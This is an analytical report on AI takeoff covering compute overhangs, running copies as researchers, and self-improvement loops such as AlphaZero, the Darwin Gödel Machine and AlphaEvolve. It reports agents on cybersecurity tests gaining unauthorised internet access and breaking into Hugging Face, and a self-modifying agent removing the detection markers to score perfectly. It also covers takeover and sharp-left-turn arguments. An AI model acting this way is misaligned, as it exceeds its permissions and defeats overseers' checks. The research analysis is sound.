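- **Unused ability.** Existing models can do more than anyone has yet got out of them, and better post-training or tools would release the rest.

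Using spare hardware and unused ability would improve the best available system, while running more copies gives a company more of a system it already has. The effect on takeoff depends on the size of the overhang and how quickly people can use it up.

### How many copies a training cluster can run

In a dense model, every parameter takes part in processing every token. Each one accounts for about one multiplication and one addition, so running a model with *N* parameters costs 2*N* FLOP per token. Training does the same calculation and then works backwards through the network to find how each parameter should change, which costs another 4*N*. This is where the usual estimate of 6*ND* FLOP for training on *D* tokens comes from. If the cluster then stops training and runs the finished model, the same amount of computation yields

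tokens = 6ND / 2N = 3D

Suppose a company trains a model on 15 trillion tokens in 100 days. In the next 100 days, the same cluster could produce 45 trillion tokens, or about 5.2 million a second. That is enough to run 520,000 copies of the model at 10 tokens a second each.

The number of parameters cancels out because a larger model trained on the same text in the same time needs a proportionally larger cluster. That cluster can run as many copies of the larger model as a smaller model's training cluster can run of the smaller one. This also holds for mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token, because that reduces the compute needed for training and running by the same proportion.

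Ten tokens a second is roughly the speed of human thought. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* (2025) estimates that people think at 380 words a minute, or about 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day, which is 8.3 tokens a second. A copy of a model running at ten tokens a second, 24 hours a day, produces as many tokens in a day as a person does in about three and a half working days.

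The real number could be much smaller or larger than 520,000. Each row below changes one assumption:

| Change | Copies |
|---|---|
| Each copy runs at 100 tokens a second | 52,000 |
| Running the model uses the chips a quarter as efficiently as training did | 130,000 |
| Half the cluster goes to experiments and new training runs | 260,000 |
| Less precise arithmetic doubles the speed | 1.04 million |
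| The company uses ten times as many chips as it trained on | 5.2 million |
| A distilled model a tenth of the size does the job as well | 5.2 million |

The loss of efficiency is hard to avoid. A model produces text one token at a time, and the chips spend much of that time waiting for data from memory. Epoch AI assumes the chips achieve only 5 to 30 per cent of their peak speed. Long prompts reduce efficiency further, because each copy of the model needs memory for all the text it has processed.

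### From copies to researchers

Chan and colleagues estimate that once AI systems reach expert level at AI research, a leading developer could run the equivalent of millions of top researchers. They start from OpenAI's capacity to generate about 10¹³ tokens a day. They count 500,000 tokens as one researcher's working day, because models produced that many on average in runs of up to eight hours on a benchmark of AI research tasks. Dividing the daily capacity by this figure gives 20 million researchers. They allow a factor of ten either way, for a range of 2 million to 200 million.

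The cluster in the worked example produces 450 billion tokens a day, which is equivalent to 900,000 researchers by the same method. The difference comes entirely from the number of chips, because Chan and colleagues count all the computing power OpenAI uses to run models, while the example counts one training cluster.

The conversion from tokens to work is much less certain. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI's models produced about 19 trillion tokens a day in 2025. Comparing this with human thinking speed gives the equivalent of 80 million workers. Comparing it with the tokens that GPT-5 used on software tasks of known length gives between 2.4 million and 24 million. Epoch AI's combined estimate was 7 million, with a 90 per cent interval from 400,000 to about 300 million. An older method, which divides available computing power by that of a human brain, gives about 100,000.

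Chan and colleagues also assume that an expert-level system would cost about as much to run as today's models. If the first such system had to produce 100 times as many tokens to match a researcher, their estimate of 20 million would fall to 200,000. According to *Counting AGIs*, a LessWrong post, the world would look almost unchanged just after human-level systems arrived if they were expensive to run, but a hundred million of them would have an effect similar to doubling the American workforce.

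The chips are already in use. Sevilla (2026), in *Is a compute crunch coming?*, found that demand for tokens appears to be growing much faster than supply. A company that wanted a million AI researchers would have to take computing power away from paying customers. But it could put that computing power to use within days, because a finished model is a file that servers can load in minutes or hours.

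Supply is also growing. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* reports that capacity for running agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing power grew 2.6-fold. In *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, Li and Bye (2026) used forecasts of memory-chip shipments to estimate that hardware produced over about two years could run tens to hundreds of millions of agents based on today's most capable models, or billions of cheaper ones.

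A million copies of a model that can't solve a problem may still fail to solve it. But a company can run fewer copies and get more ability from each by letting it think longer or try many solutions, though extra thinking stops helping beyond some point. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* cites an estimate that using 10 to 100 times as much compute to run a model can substitute for about a tenfold increase in training compute. On that estimate, the cluster could run between 5,200 and 52,000 copies that perform as if they had been trained with about ten times as much compute.

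Copies also have to work together. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* summarises a 2026 report in which the economist Phil Trammell argues that progress could be limited by how well millions of virtual researchers can divide their work and recombine the results. Chan and colleagues describe the largest example of spontaneous cooperation so far. OpenAI gave about 1,200 agents cybersecurity tests to complete in isolation from one another, but the agents set up a makeshift message board, gained unauthorised access to the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. So more than a thousand copies can coordinate without anyone organising them, but the cluster could run a few hundred times as many, and research is harder to divide than a search for security holes.

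### Modern chess programs on old computers

Spare hardware is difficult to measure because nobody can run an algorithm that doesn't exist yet, but researchers can run current algorithms on old computers. *Measuring hardware overhang* (Hippke, 2020) did this with chess, where players' strength is measured by their Elo rating. A player rated 100 points above an opponent should score about 64 per cent against them.

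In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov, the world chess champion, using 30 processors and 480 special chess chips. Hippke took Stockfish 8, one of the strongest modern programs, and limited how many positions it could examine for each move, to imitate slower machines. Stockfish still played at Kasparov's level with the computing power of a 1994 desktop. Hippke estimated the overhang at slightly more than ten years, or a factor of 100 to 1,000 in computing power.

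Hippke's 2021 recheck, *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)*, replaced general processor speed ratings with measurements of Stockfish's speed on old machines. This moved the estimated date when a desktop running Stockfish could have matched Kasparov from 1994 to 1997. The desktop programs available at the time reached that level only around 2006, so programmers needed roughly a decade to use what the hardware of 1997 could already do.

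There was less to gain on very slow computers, because even a good algorithm needs some minimum amount of computation before it helps. Halving the number of positions Stockfish examined per move lowered its rating by 14 Elo points when it started from 17 million positions, but by 335 points when it started from only 8,500.

In a third experiment, *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware*, the 2013 version of Stockfish needed 32 times as much computation to match the 2021 version. Good desktop processors became about eight times faster between those years. Hippke concluded that better algorithms explain 50 to 70 per cent of the improvement over the period.

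A 32-fold gain in eight years is about 1.5-fold a year. Software efficiency in language models has been rising threefold a year or more, and a decade at threefold a year would multiply it by about 59,000. It would then be clear in 2036 that the chips of 2026 could have done far more than anyone got out of them. Any field with steadily improving algorithms leaves an overhang that is visible in hindsight, but this doesn't mean that a sudden leap was possible at the time. A takeoff scenario needs a decade's worth of improvements to arrive together, and in chess they came one at a time.

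The new algorithm also has to run well on the old hardware. Leela Chess Zero, a program based on a neural network, lost more strength than Stockfish on slow processors, and some of its networks might not run on the oldest machines at all. Hippke expects the same problem in future if advanced AI needs a kind of chip that is still rare. Existing chips would be of little use, and factories would first have to make more of the new kind.

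### Ability that better methods released

An improvement to a finished model can come from a better prompt, a web browser, or a short period of extra training. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, compared such methods by asking how much more training compute would have produced the same improvement. If a model trained with compute *C* performs as well with the new method as a model trained with *C*′ does without it, then

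compute-equivalent gain = C′ / C

For example, researchers gave a 6.7-billion-parameter model a calculator, a search engine and other tools. The resulting system, Toolformer, beat GPT-3 on tests of factual knowledge and arithmetic. GPT-3 was trained with about 20 times as much compute, so on those tests, adding the tools was equivalent to increasing training compute more than 20-fold.

| Method | Gain | One-time cost, as a share of training | Cost of each use |
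|---|---|---|---|
| Tools (Toolformer) | More than 20 on facts, arithmetic and dates | 0.1% | Unchanged |
| Chain-of-thought prompting | More than 9 on many benchmarks | None | 10 times higher |
| Choosing the best of 100 solutions with a trained checker | More than 26 on a mathematics benchmark | 0.05% | 200 times higher |
| Training on instructions and human preferences (InstructGPT) | More than 3,900 at following instructions, none on many language tests | 0.3% | Unchanged |

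Most of the methods that Davidson and colleagues reviewed improved performance as much as a more than fivefold increase in training compute would, and some as much as a more than twentyfold increase. If effective compute grows twelvefold a year, a fivefold increase equals about 8 months of ordinary progress and a twentyfold increase about 14 months. The extra training typically used less than 1 per cent as much compute as the original run.

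The last row of the table shows why adding these numbers to a forecast of general ability could be misleading. A factor of 3,900 would equal more than three years of progress, but InstructGPT made no difference on many tests. Davidson and colleagues based their estimates on published results rather than their own experiments, so many of the figures are only lower bounds.

It is also unknown how well the methods combine. Four fivefold gains would multiply to a 625-fold gain, or about two and a half years of progress, if each method worked as well after the others as it did alone. Several probably overlap, since they are different ways of using more computation on each answer. *Forecasting future gains due to post-training enhancements* concludes that existing data can't settle the question and calls for experiments.

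The methods date from roughly 2020 to 2023. Part of GPT-3's unused ability went undiscovered for about 20 months, until researchers published chain-of-thought prompting. Some other methods could not have improved older models, because they work only once a model is large enough.

Better models may leave more room for gains from methods found after release. Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that simple additions such as basic tools help less as models improve, while complex systems with many agents and tools can help more. They add that developers can't try every system before release, and that a successful design spreads freely once someone publishes it. The harness that a small team built for the ARC-AGI-3 games fits this description.

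### The scale-up of reinforcement learning

The largest recent overhang came from a training method, reinforcement learning. Until 2024, developers used nearly all their training compute for pretraining. OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024. It reported that o3, released in April 2025, used about ten times as much compute for reinforcement learning as o1. In July 2025, xAI reported that it had used about as much compute for reinforcement learning on Grok 4 as for pretraining.

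The chips needed to scale up reinforcement learning already existed, so its compute could grow much faster than the supply of hardware. Suppose a company uses 1 per cent as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pretraining, then raises the amount tenfold every five months. Reinforcement learning catches up with pretraining after ten months, the same time that passed between o1 and Grok 4, and until then its compute grows about 250-fold a year. After that, most of the overhang is gone, and reinforcement learning can't grow much faster than total training compute, which grows about fivefold a year.

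A 2025 essay listed in Epoch AI's *AI software progress* fits this account. It explains why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5, and predicts that GPT-6 probably won't repeat this. A company can do less pretraining while it has another way to improve its models with less compute, but it has to return to larger training runs as the gains from that method run out.

The results were broad, and most of Epoch AI's measures of progress sped up around that time. The method also made other overhangs more useful because models trained this way benefit much more from extra thinking time than earlier ones did, as Goemans and colleagues explain. This is the best precedent for an overhang that speeds up frontier AI in general. The overhang took most of a year to use up, and the gains appeared over several releases.

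### An undiscovered algorithm and a huge stock of chips

All these precedents involve improvements to familiar methods. In the most extreme scenario, someone discovers a fundamentally better way to learn when companies already own millions of chips. A system trained this way passes human ability during its first large training run, and its developer then runs a million copies. Two writers have made the best-known cases for such a jump.

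Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute predicted in 2022 that AI would take a "sharp left turn". Soares argued that a system will at some point begin to generalise so well that it quickly masters fields far outside its training, such as physics and biological engineering. Soares expected this jump to be dangerous because the system's safety training would not generalise as far.

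The main evidence is human evolution. Natural selection favored ancestors who were good at finding food, raising children and dealing with rivals. It never selected for skill at physics, yet the brain it produced can do physics. A chimpanzee's brain is about a third the size of a human's and has much the same parts, so a fairly small change in design seems to have made the difference between cracking nuts with stones and walking on the Moon. If the sciences share enough underlying structure, one improvement could make an AI system capable in all of them too.

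Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies the brain, set out a more specific version in "Foom and Doom" (2025). Byrnes doesn't expect language models to reach superintelligence, but argues that a far more powerful learning algorithm than today's must exist, because people invented language, science and technology without a corpus to imitate, using brains that each run on about 20 watts. Byrnes expects this algorithm to be fairly simple, and guesses that a human-level system could run on something like a single gaming graphics card.

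This also responds to Christiano's argument that a worse version of a technology usually arrives earlier and attracts investment. Byrnes accepts that a worse version will come first, but thinks hardly anyone will care, because language models will already do everything it can do. He thinks that by the time it looks impressive, reaching superintelligence might take between zero and 30 more person-years of work.

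The human brain's computation gives a rough estimate of the overhang. If a brain performs 10¹⁵ FLOP a second, the figure Epoch AI uses, then 30 years of human experience takes about 10²⁴ FLOP. That is three times the training compute of GPT-3 and a twentieth of GPT-4's. In 2025, the chips OpenAI used to run models could have done that much arithmetic in under three hours. But some learning has to happen in order, such as algebra before calculus. A system that learned at 100 times human speed would still need nearly four months to get through 30 years of experience.

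The stock of chips also grows while the algorithm remains undiscovered. According to Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, total capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. At that rate, if the discovery came two years later, about 11 times as much computing capacity would be available.

### The dispute over evolution

In 2023, Quintin Pope, a machine learning researcher, replied to the evolutionary argument by arguing that human progress sped up for a reason that doesn't apply to AI. Before culture, animals passed on their genes but almost nothing they had learned. Pope estimates that a brain makes about two updates a second, or 1.2 billion in a 20-year generation, while evolution makes one per generation. When people began to teach one another, they could pass on some of what they had learned. Even if only a ten-thousandth of each generation's learning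 survived in its culture, culture would advance about 100,000 times faster than evolution.

AI developers throw away far less learning than this. They put most of the compute into one large model and keep the result. They usually train each new model from scratch, but reusing the training of earlier models would save little, because each model uses so much more compute than the last. If each model uses five times as much as the one before, all the earlier models together used only a quarter as much as the newest.

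A weakness in Pope's explanation of human history is that many animals also learn from their parents, yet none has built a civilisation. Something must have made human teaching cumulative, and researchers disagree about whether it was language, larger social groups, competition to outwit rivals, or a combination. This weakness doesn't restore the original argument, because nobody can say that AI is about to repeat the human jump without knowing what caused it.

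A better objection is that a large stock of unused experience may have built up since Pope wrote, because deployed models lose what they learn from each prompt. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's models generated 19 trillion tokens a day in 2025, more than the entire training text of the model in the worked example. A company that found a reliable way to keep what its models' copies learn would have far more experience to learn from. But much of that experience is repetitive, and a day's use roughly equals one training set, far below the billion-to-one ratio in Pope's account of evolution. The experiments with agents' notes also show that making learning last is still difficult.

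Pope allows that a fast takeoff could happen if AI systems do AI research or improve their own training data, but argues that human evolution isn't a reason to expect one.

### A sudden hundredfold scale-up

In a discussion of Pope's argument, Byrnes offered DeepMind's AlphaZero as a different analogy. AlphaZero learned chess and Go by playing against itself, and it became superhuman within days even though it was one of the first systems of its kind. Language models in 2023 couldn't improve in this open-ended way. Byrnes suggested that a takeoff could begin when someone found a way to make them do so.

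Ryan Greenblatt, another AI safety researcher, replied by spelling out what would have to happen:

1. Progress with existing methods stalls, for example because developers run out of data.
2. For years, nobody finds an alternative that works at all.
3. Someone finds one that works very well, before anyone has found one that works moderately well.
4. Developers scale it up a hundredfold in a short time, using chips they already have.
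5. The result is capable enough to take over.

Greenblatt accepted that this sequence would produce a fast takeoff. But the same would be true of any algorithm, not just self-directed learning. The fast takeoff depends entirely on the third step, which Greenblatt saw no reason to expect. If developers needed this kind of learning, they would probably get an inefficient version first and improve it.

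If effective compute grows twelvefold a year, a hundredfold increase equals about 22 months of progress. That is roughly the gap between the leading models of early 2025 and those of today, so it would be a large jump if it came all at once. The effect on MMLU-Pro, a benchmark covering many subjects, would be more modest, with a model's score rising from 50 to about 83 per cent. A ten-thousandfold increase would equal nearly four years of progress, roughly the gap between GPT-4 and today's leading models. If it started from human-level AI, a jump of that size could plausibly count as a fast takeoff by itself.

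So far, events have gone more as Greenblatt expected. Reinforcement learning on mathematics and code, a limited form of the learning that Byrnes described, started weak and improved over many months. It also works best where a computer can check the answer, as it can with a finished game of chess. AlphaZero had that advantage, but it did not take chess from human to superhuman level, because older programs had already been superhuman for more than a decade.

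Byrnes could reply that none of this is the missing algorithm, and that an algorithm nobody has found leaves no trend to measure. That is true, so the absence of warning signs is weak evidence against this scenario. The Transformer, the closest known case of a major new design, is an ambiguous precedent. Its advantage over older designs seems to grow with scale, but developers took years to scale it up. The sudden fall in OpenAI's pretraining loss in 2026 would be a better precedent if gw is right that one fix made two years of stored research usable.

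### Grades and missing steps

Cheap copies get the highest grade because companies already generate trillions of tokens a day, as many as the scenarios require. The grade covers only how many copies a company can run and how quickly it can start them.

| Version | Time to use up in known cases | Grade | Missing step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap copies | Hours to days | *Demonstration at the size and speed the scenario needs* | Hundreds of thousands of copies do a researcher's whole job and combine their results into faster progress. |
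| Unused ability | Months to about two years | *Frontier demonstration in leading general models* | A new method takes an existing model from human level to far beyond it on most kinds of work. |
| Spare hardware | About ten years in chess | *Narrow demonstration in a full-size system* | An algorithm gives general AI a hundredfold gain on existing chips within weeks of its discovery. |
| An undiscovered learning algorithm that leads straight to superintelligence | No known case | *Argument only* | A new kind of system beats language models at learning unfamiliar subjects, then keeps improving rapidly as developers give it chips they already own. |

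## Self-improvement loops in laboratory experiments

A compute overhang runs out once developers have used it, but a self-improvement loop could in principle keep producing gains. Researchers have built many small loops of this kind, and most improve something. For takeoff, it matters whether a loop improves only its product or also the system that makes the improvements.

When an AI system speeds up the program that trains its successor, the successor may arrive sooner and be better at finding the next improvement. Speeding up a video game creates no such feedback, because it doesn't make the system better at speeding up programs. An experimenter can test whether the feedback matters by repeating the run with the improver frozen at its starting version. If both runs do equally well, the feedback contributed nothing.

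### The arithmetic of a weak loop

Suppose each gain produces a further gain *k* times as large, where *k* is Yudkowsky's multiplication factor. A first gain of 1 leads to a gain of *k*, then *k*², and so on. If *k* is below 1, the total is

1 + k + k² + k³ + … = 1 / (1 − k)

If each improvement leads to another *k* times as large, the total gain is 1/(1 − *k*) times the original. With *k* = 0.5, a loop that runs forever only doubles the original gain, and with *k* = 0.1 it adds 11 per cent. The total rises steeply as *k* approaches 1, to 10 times the original at *k* = 0.9 and 100 times at *k* = 0.99, so an experiment would have to measure *k* very precisely to distinguish a modest loop from a powerful one. The formula also assumes that *k* stays constant, but in practice it may fall, because people and machines tend to find the easy improvements first.

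### Self-play in board games

DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero (2017) learned Go from the rules alone, starting with random moves. Its loop had four steps:

1. A neural network looks at a position and estimates which moves are promising and who will win.
2. A search program uses these estimates to explore possible continuations, and usually finds a better move than the network would have chosen by itself.
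3. The system plays whole games against itself this way, and the rules determine the winner.
4. Training adjusts the network to predict the moves that the search chose and the results of the games.

After three days of training by playing against itself, AlphaGo Zero won all 100 games against the version of AlphaGo that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol. Its successor, AlphaZero, used the same method for chess and overtook Stockfish after about four hours of training on thousands of specialised chips.

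This loop does improve part of its own training process, since a better network guides a better search, which provides better moves to learn from. But DeepMind's researchers held the search procedure, the learning algorithm and the size of the network fixed. Playing strength rose quickly at first and then levelled off.

*SPADE* (2026) traces self-play back to TD-Gammon, a backgammon program from the early 1990s, and applies it to language models in synthetic environments that a computer can run.

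### Models trained on their own checked answers

In STaR, a method from 2022, a language model wrote out its reasoning for questions with known answers. The researchers kept the reasoning that led to right answers. When the model failed, they showed it the answer and asked for reasoning that would lead to it. They then fine-tuned the model on the reasoning they had kept and repeated the process. A model with 6 billion parameters reached 72.5 per cent on a test of common sense, about the same as a fine-tuned GPT-3 roughly 30 times its size. The method still depended on people to supply questions and answers, and it kept bad reasoning that happened to reach the right answer.

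Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, removed the need for supplied questions by having one model both write and solve programming puzzles. The model proposes a short program and an input, and Python runs the program twice to check that it works and gives the same output each time. The model then has to work out the output, find an input that produces a given output, or reconstruct a program from examples. Python checks the answer. If the model solves a puzzle in a fraction *s* of its attempts, the reward for having written it is

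reward = 1 − s, or 0 if s is 0 or 1

A puzzle that the model solves one time in eight scores 0.875, while one that it always or never solves scores zero. This scoring keeps the puzzles difficult but solvable as the model improves.

The researchers supplied only one example, a program that returns its input unchanged. The average score of a 7-billion-parameter coding model on mathematics and coding benchmarks rose from 40.2 to 50.4. Its mathematics score rose from 23.9 to 39.1, although it had practised only on code. Its overall average was 1.8 points higher than that of the best comparable model trained on problems that people had collected.

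Larger models gained more, improving by 5.7 points with 3 billion parameters, 10.2 with 7 billion and 13.2 with 14 billion. On tasks like those in training, the smallest model levelled off while the others kept improving. This suggests that better models may improve faster, but the larger models got their advantage from ordinary pretraining. A fast takeoff would require the loop itself to make a model better at learning from the next round, and comparing models of different sizes can't show whether it does.

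R-Zero (2025) trains two copies of a model separately, without a Python program to check answers. One copy, the Challenger, writes questions, and the other, the Solver, answers them. The Challenger earns a reward for questions that leave the Solver uncertain, measured by how much the Solver's repeated answers disagree. According to *SPADE*, R-Zero stops improving after a few rounds, while PasoDoble, a later system that bases its questions on a store of pretraining knowledge, keeps improving beyond that point.

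Researchers have since extended this approach to other tasks. *Dr. Zero* (2026) trains agents to answer questions by searching for information, and these agents match or beat strong systems trained on human-curated data. *J-Zero* (2026) adds a judge to the Challenger and Solver.

*Direct Self-Evolving Optimization* (Deng, Wang and Wang, 2026) reports the result most relevant to takeoff. Its method doesn't train the Challenger. A frozen model writes and varies the questions, and the method selects those that suit the current Solver. The Solver reasoned about as well as one trained with R-Zero, in less than half the time. The questions still adapted to the Solver, but the model that wrote them didn't have to improve. At least in this setup, the feedback meant to make the Challenger better at improving the Solver seems to have added little.

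### Agents that rewrite their own code

A coding agent is a language model plus ordinary software, so an agent that can program can edit part of itself. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber once proposed a "Gödel machine", which would rewrite its own code only after proving that the change was beneficial. Such proofs are impossible in practice for today's agents. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, replaced them with tests:

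1. The system picks an agent from an archive, favouring those with high scores and few descendants.
2. That agent reads the logs of its own benchmark attempts, proposes a new feature and adds it to its own code.
3. The modified agent attempts a set of programming tasks.
4. If it can still edit code, it joins the archive, even if it scored worse than its parent.

The archive lets the system return to a version that looked unpromising. Two of the best agent's ancestors scored worse than their parents.

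| Test | Starting agent | Best agent after 80 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench (fixing problems in real software) | 20.0% | 50.0% |
| Polyglot (exercises in several programming languages) | 14.2% | 30.7% |
| SWE-bench, with a newer model in the same agent | 19.0% | 59.5% |
| Polyglot, using the agent developed on SWE-bench | 14.2% | 28.9% |

The last two rows show that the changes were useful beyond the model and benchmark for which the system had selected them. The changes included a tool for viewing specific lines of a file instead of the whole file, and a procedure for making several attempts and choosing the best.

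Zhang and colleagues also ran the comparison with a frozen improver, so that the original agent made all the changes. Gains in that run soon tapered off, while the self-modifying system kept improving. This is the best laboratory evidence that a loop has improved its own improver.

However, the agent's language model and the procedure for choosing parents never changed. The starting agent was deliberately simple, which left room for easy improvements. After two weeks of computation, the best agent was about as good as the best human-designed open-source agent, but worse than the leading commercial ones. The experiment did not show that later rounds produced larger gains than earlier ones, though acceleration is hard to detect on a benchmark with a maximum score.

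The system also relies on the assumption that an agent with a higher coding score is better at improving itself. The Huxley-Gödel Machine, a successor described in *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), drops that assumption and scores an agent by how productive its whole line of descendants is, which is closer to measuring what matters for takeoff. Another successor, Live-SWE-Agent, rewrites its own tools while working on a task.

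### Searching for algorithms that speed up AI training

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve improves programs other than its own code, but some of those programs help train the models it uses. According to *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), AlphaEvolve keeps a population of programs, uses a language model to modify some of the better ones, and scores the results with an evaluator that the user usually supplies. High-scoring programs are then modified further.

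Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, report three results that bear on AI development:

- **Training.** AlphaEvolve sped up a kernel, a small program for a frequently repeated calculation, by an average of 23 per cent. This cut the training time of Google's Gemini models by 1 per cent.
- **Data centres.** A new rule for assigning jobs to machines recovers 0.7 per cent of Google's computing power, which would otherwise sit idle.
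- **Chips.** It removed unnecessary parts from a circuit in a forthcoming AI chip, although Google's existing design software independently found the same improvement.

Gemini models power AlphaEvolve, so the first result completes a loop, but a weak one. If a kernel that runs 1.23 times as fast saves 1 per cent of training time, the original kernel took up only about 5 per cent of that time, and even an infinitely fast one could save no more than that. The loop therefore has to keep finding new parts to improve. If each round took three months and cut training time by a further 1 per cent, halving training time would take about 17 years. Running many searches in parallel could make the pace much faster, but Novikov and colleagues describe the gains as moderate and say that each feedback cycle takes months.

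AlphaEvolve also improves its own search in one limited way, by rewriting the instructions it gives the language model. When the researchers turned this off, its results on matrix multiplication got worse.

A year later, Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) described the system as a regular tool for designing AI chips. In two days, the system found better rules for what to keep in a computer's fast memory, a job that had taken people months. The payments company Klarna used it to double the training speed of one of its largest models. This gain is far larger than the 1 per cent for Gemini, probably because Google's engineers had already optimised Gemini's training heavily.

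Other teams have built similar systems. *CodeEvolve* (2025) describes an open-source system that matches or beats AlphaEvolve's reported results on five of nine problems. *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (2026) cites several newer ones, including EvoX, which applies "meta-evolution" to the search process itself. *CompoundingKernel* (2026) continues the work on kernels.

### Why verifiers mark where loops work

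The most successful loops above all have a *verifier*, a reliable way to check results that doesn't depend on the model's own output. AlphaZero could check results against the rules of chess, Absolute Zero could run Python code, and AlphaEvolve could time a kernel. A verifier adds information that the model doesn't have. A model that solves a problem 5 per cent of the time will almost certainly solve it at least once in 100 independent attempts. If a verifier can pick out the successful attempt, the model can learn from it.

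The verifier has to be more accurate when problems are harder. Suppose it accepts every right answer but also 2 per cent of wrong ones:

| Share of the model's attempts that are right | Share of accepted answers that are right |
|---|---|
| 50% | 98% |
| 5% | 72% |
| 0.5% | 20% |

A verifier that works well on easy problems can let many errors into the training data on hard ones, where a model has the most to learn. A proof checker almost never accepts a wrong proof, so it remains useful at any difficulty. Unit tests, which run a program on chosen inputs, are less reliable because a faulty program can pass them all.

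*Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* ranks ways of checking answers from strongest to weakest, starting with formal verifiers and ending with a model's assessment of its own work. In the papers it surveys, loops with stronger checks improve more. It also cites a study by Huang and others, which found that without outside feedback, language models mostly fail to correct their own reasoning and can make their answers worse. In a study of literary translation, revision improved style and fluency more, and more consistently, than accuracy.

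A model can still improve without a verifier if it is better at recognising good answers than at producing them. Researchers call this difference the *generation–verification gap*. Suppose a model's answers are right 40 per cent of the time, but those it rates most highly are right 55 per cent of the time. Training on the highly rated answers could bring it close to 55 per cent. To improve further, the model would have to recognise the better answers among its new ones. In *Mind the Gap* (2024), Song and colleagues found that one measure of the gap grows with pretraining compute, but that the gains from repeated self-improvement without new outside information level off after two or three rounds.

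How much easier it is to check an answer than to produce one also depends on the subject. Checking a completed Sudoku is much easier than solving one, but checking a claim about who wrote an obscure novel takes the same knowledge as naming the author. Majority voting, another common substitute for a verifier, has a similar limit. If there are two possible answers and a model is right 60 per cent of the time, the majority of nine independent attempts is right 73 per cent of the time. At 40 per cent, the majority is right only 27 per cent of the time, and training on the majority answers would reinforce the model's mistakes.

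*G-Zero* (2026) is the main challenge to the view that self-improvement loops need verifiers. One model writes hints aimed at another's weaknesses, and the second learns to produce the improved answers without the hints. The paper concludes that models can improve at open-ended tasks using only internal feedback. This is plausible, since models often contain knowledge they don't use by default. But the hints also come from a model, so it is unclear how the process could take the models far beyond their combined knowledge.

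In AI research, a computer can measure whether a new kernel is faster, but it has no comparable test for whether a research question is worth asking. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* treats choosing what to evaluate as a separate problem that better verifiers would not solve.

### Gaming the score and losing variety

Even a loop with an automatic score can improve the score without improving what it is meant to measure, and running such a loop faster would only produce more of the wrong result. Zhang and colleagues gave their system the goal of stopping an agent from falsely claiming to have used its tools. One version got a perfect score by removing the markers the researchers used to detect these false claims.

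A milder version of this problem appeared when Google researchers used AlphaEvolve to design probes, which are small classifiers that read a model's internal activity. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes how they ran a small search, investigated why results on separate test data lagged behind the score the system was optimising, and then ran a larger search. AlphaEvolve tried about 2,500 designs, but people had to repair the evaluation between runs, which a fully automated loop would need to do itself.

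Models that train on their own output can also lose variety. Suppose 1 per cent of a model's solutions use an unusual method, and the next version trains on a random sample of 100 solutions. The sample has a 37 per cent chance of containing no example of the method. If that version then stops using the method, later versions will have no examples to learn from either.

*R-Diverse* (2026) finds that a lack of variety in self-play questions can be hard to notice. A system may produce varied questions within each round but repeat the same types from one round to the next. Its questions may also differ in wording while exercising the same reasoning skill. The paper offers remedies for both problems, but notes that self-play training often becomes unsustainable and may collapse after early gains.

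### Whether any loop has sped itself up

No experiment has demonstrated the sustained, open-ended self-improvement that Good imagined, as El Louadi (2025) says in *Humanity in the Age of AI*. The paper also claims that every experiment on self-improvement has stalled after one or two cycles, but the Darwin Gödel Machine was still making progress late in its 80 rounds. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, also state that AI systems have not yet been able to improve themselves recursively, although 20 of the 25 researchers they interviewed considered automated AI research one of the most severe and urgent AI risks.

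No laboratory loop has been shown to raise its own rate of improvement over many rounds. A good test would save the improver at rounds 0, 20, 40 and 60, then give each saved version the same unimproved agent to improve and the same computing budget. Larger gains from the later versions would show that the improver had got better. For the loop to keep accelerating, those gains would have to keep growing even as the easy improvements ran out.

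Training on checked answers gets the highest grade in the table because developers already use it to train frontier reasoning models. The grade applies only when people supply the tasks and verifiers.

| Loop | Grade | Missing step |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play in games | *Narrow demonstration in a full-size system* | Self-play keeps producing new abilities in fields without fixed rules or a clear winner. |
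| Training on checked answers, with tasks that people supply | *Frontier demonstration in leading general models* | Each round makes the model better at learning from the next. |
| Training on checked answers, with tasks that the model writes | *Narrow demonstration in a full-size system* | A leading model keeps improving for many rounds across many subjects. |
| Agents that rewrite their own code | *Narrow demonstration in a full-size system* | The agent also improves its underlying model, and later versions make larger improvements than earlier ones. |
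| Algorithm search that speeds up AI training | *Narrow demonstration in a full-size system* | Faster training leads to a better search system, which then finds larger savings. |
| Any loop that keeps raising its own rate of improvement | *Argument only* | Gains per round, for the same computing budget, keep growing over many rounds. |

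## AI systems doing AI research inside companies

Each laboratory loop covered only a small part of AI development. AI companies now use their own models in nearly every part of it, with people directing the work. A full-scale self-improvement loop would therefore probably appear inside these companies first. But most of the evidence comes from the companies themselves, and a claim like "AI does 80 per cent of the work" can mean several things.

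### What the percentage measures

The percentage of work done by AI depends on which work is counted. Epoch AI has proposed a standard list of AI research tasks so that companies can describe more precisely where AI helps. The list has six phases: deciding what to work on, designing experiments, building code and datasets, running the experiments, analysing the results and communicating them. Writing code belongs mainly to the building phase, so AI could write all the code and still do much less than half of the research.

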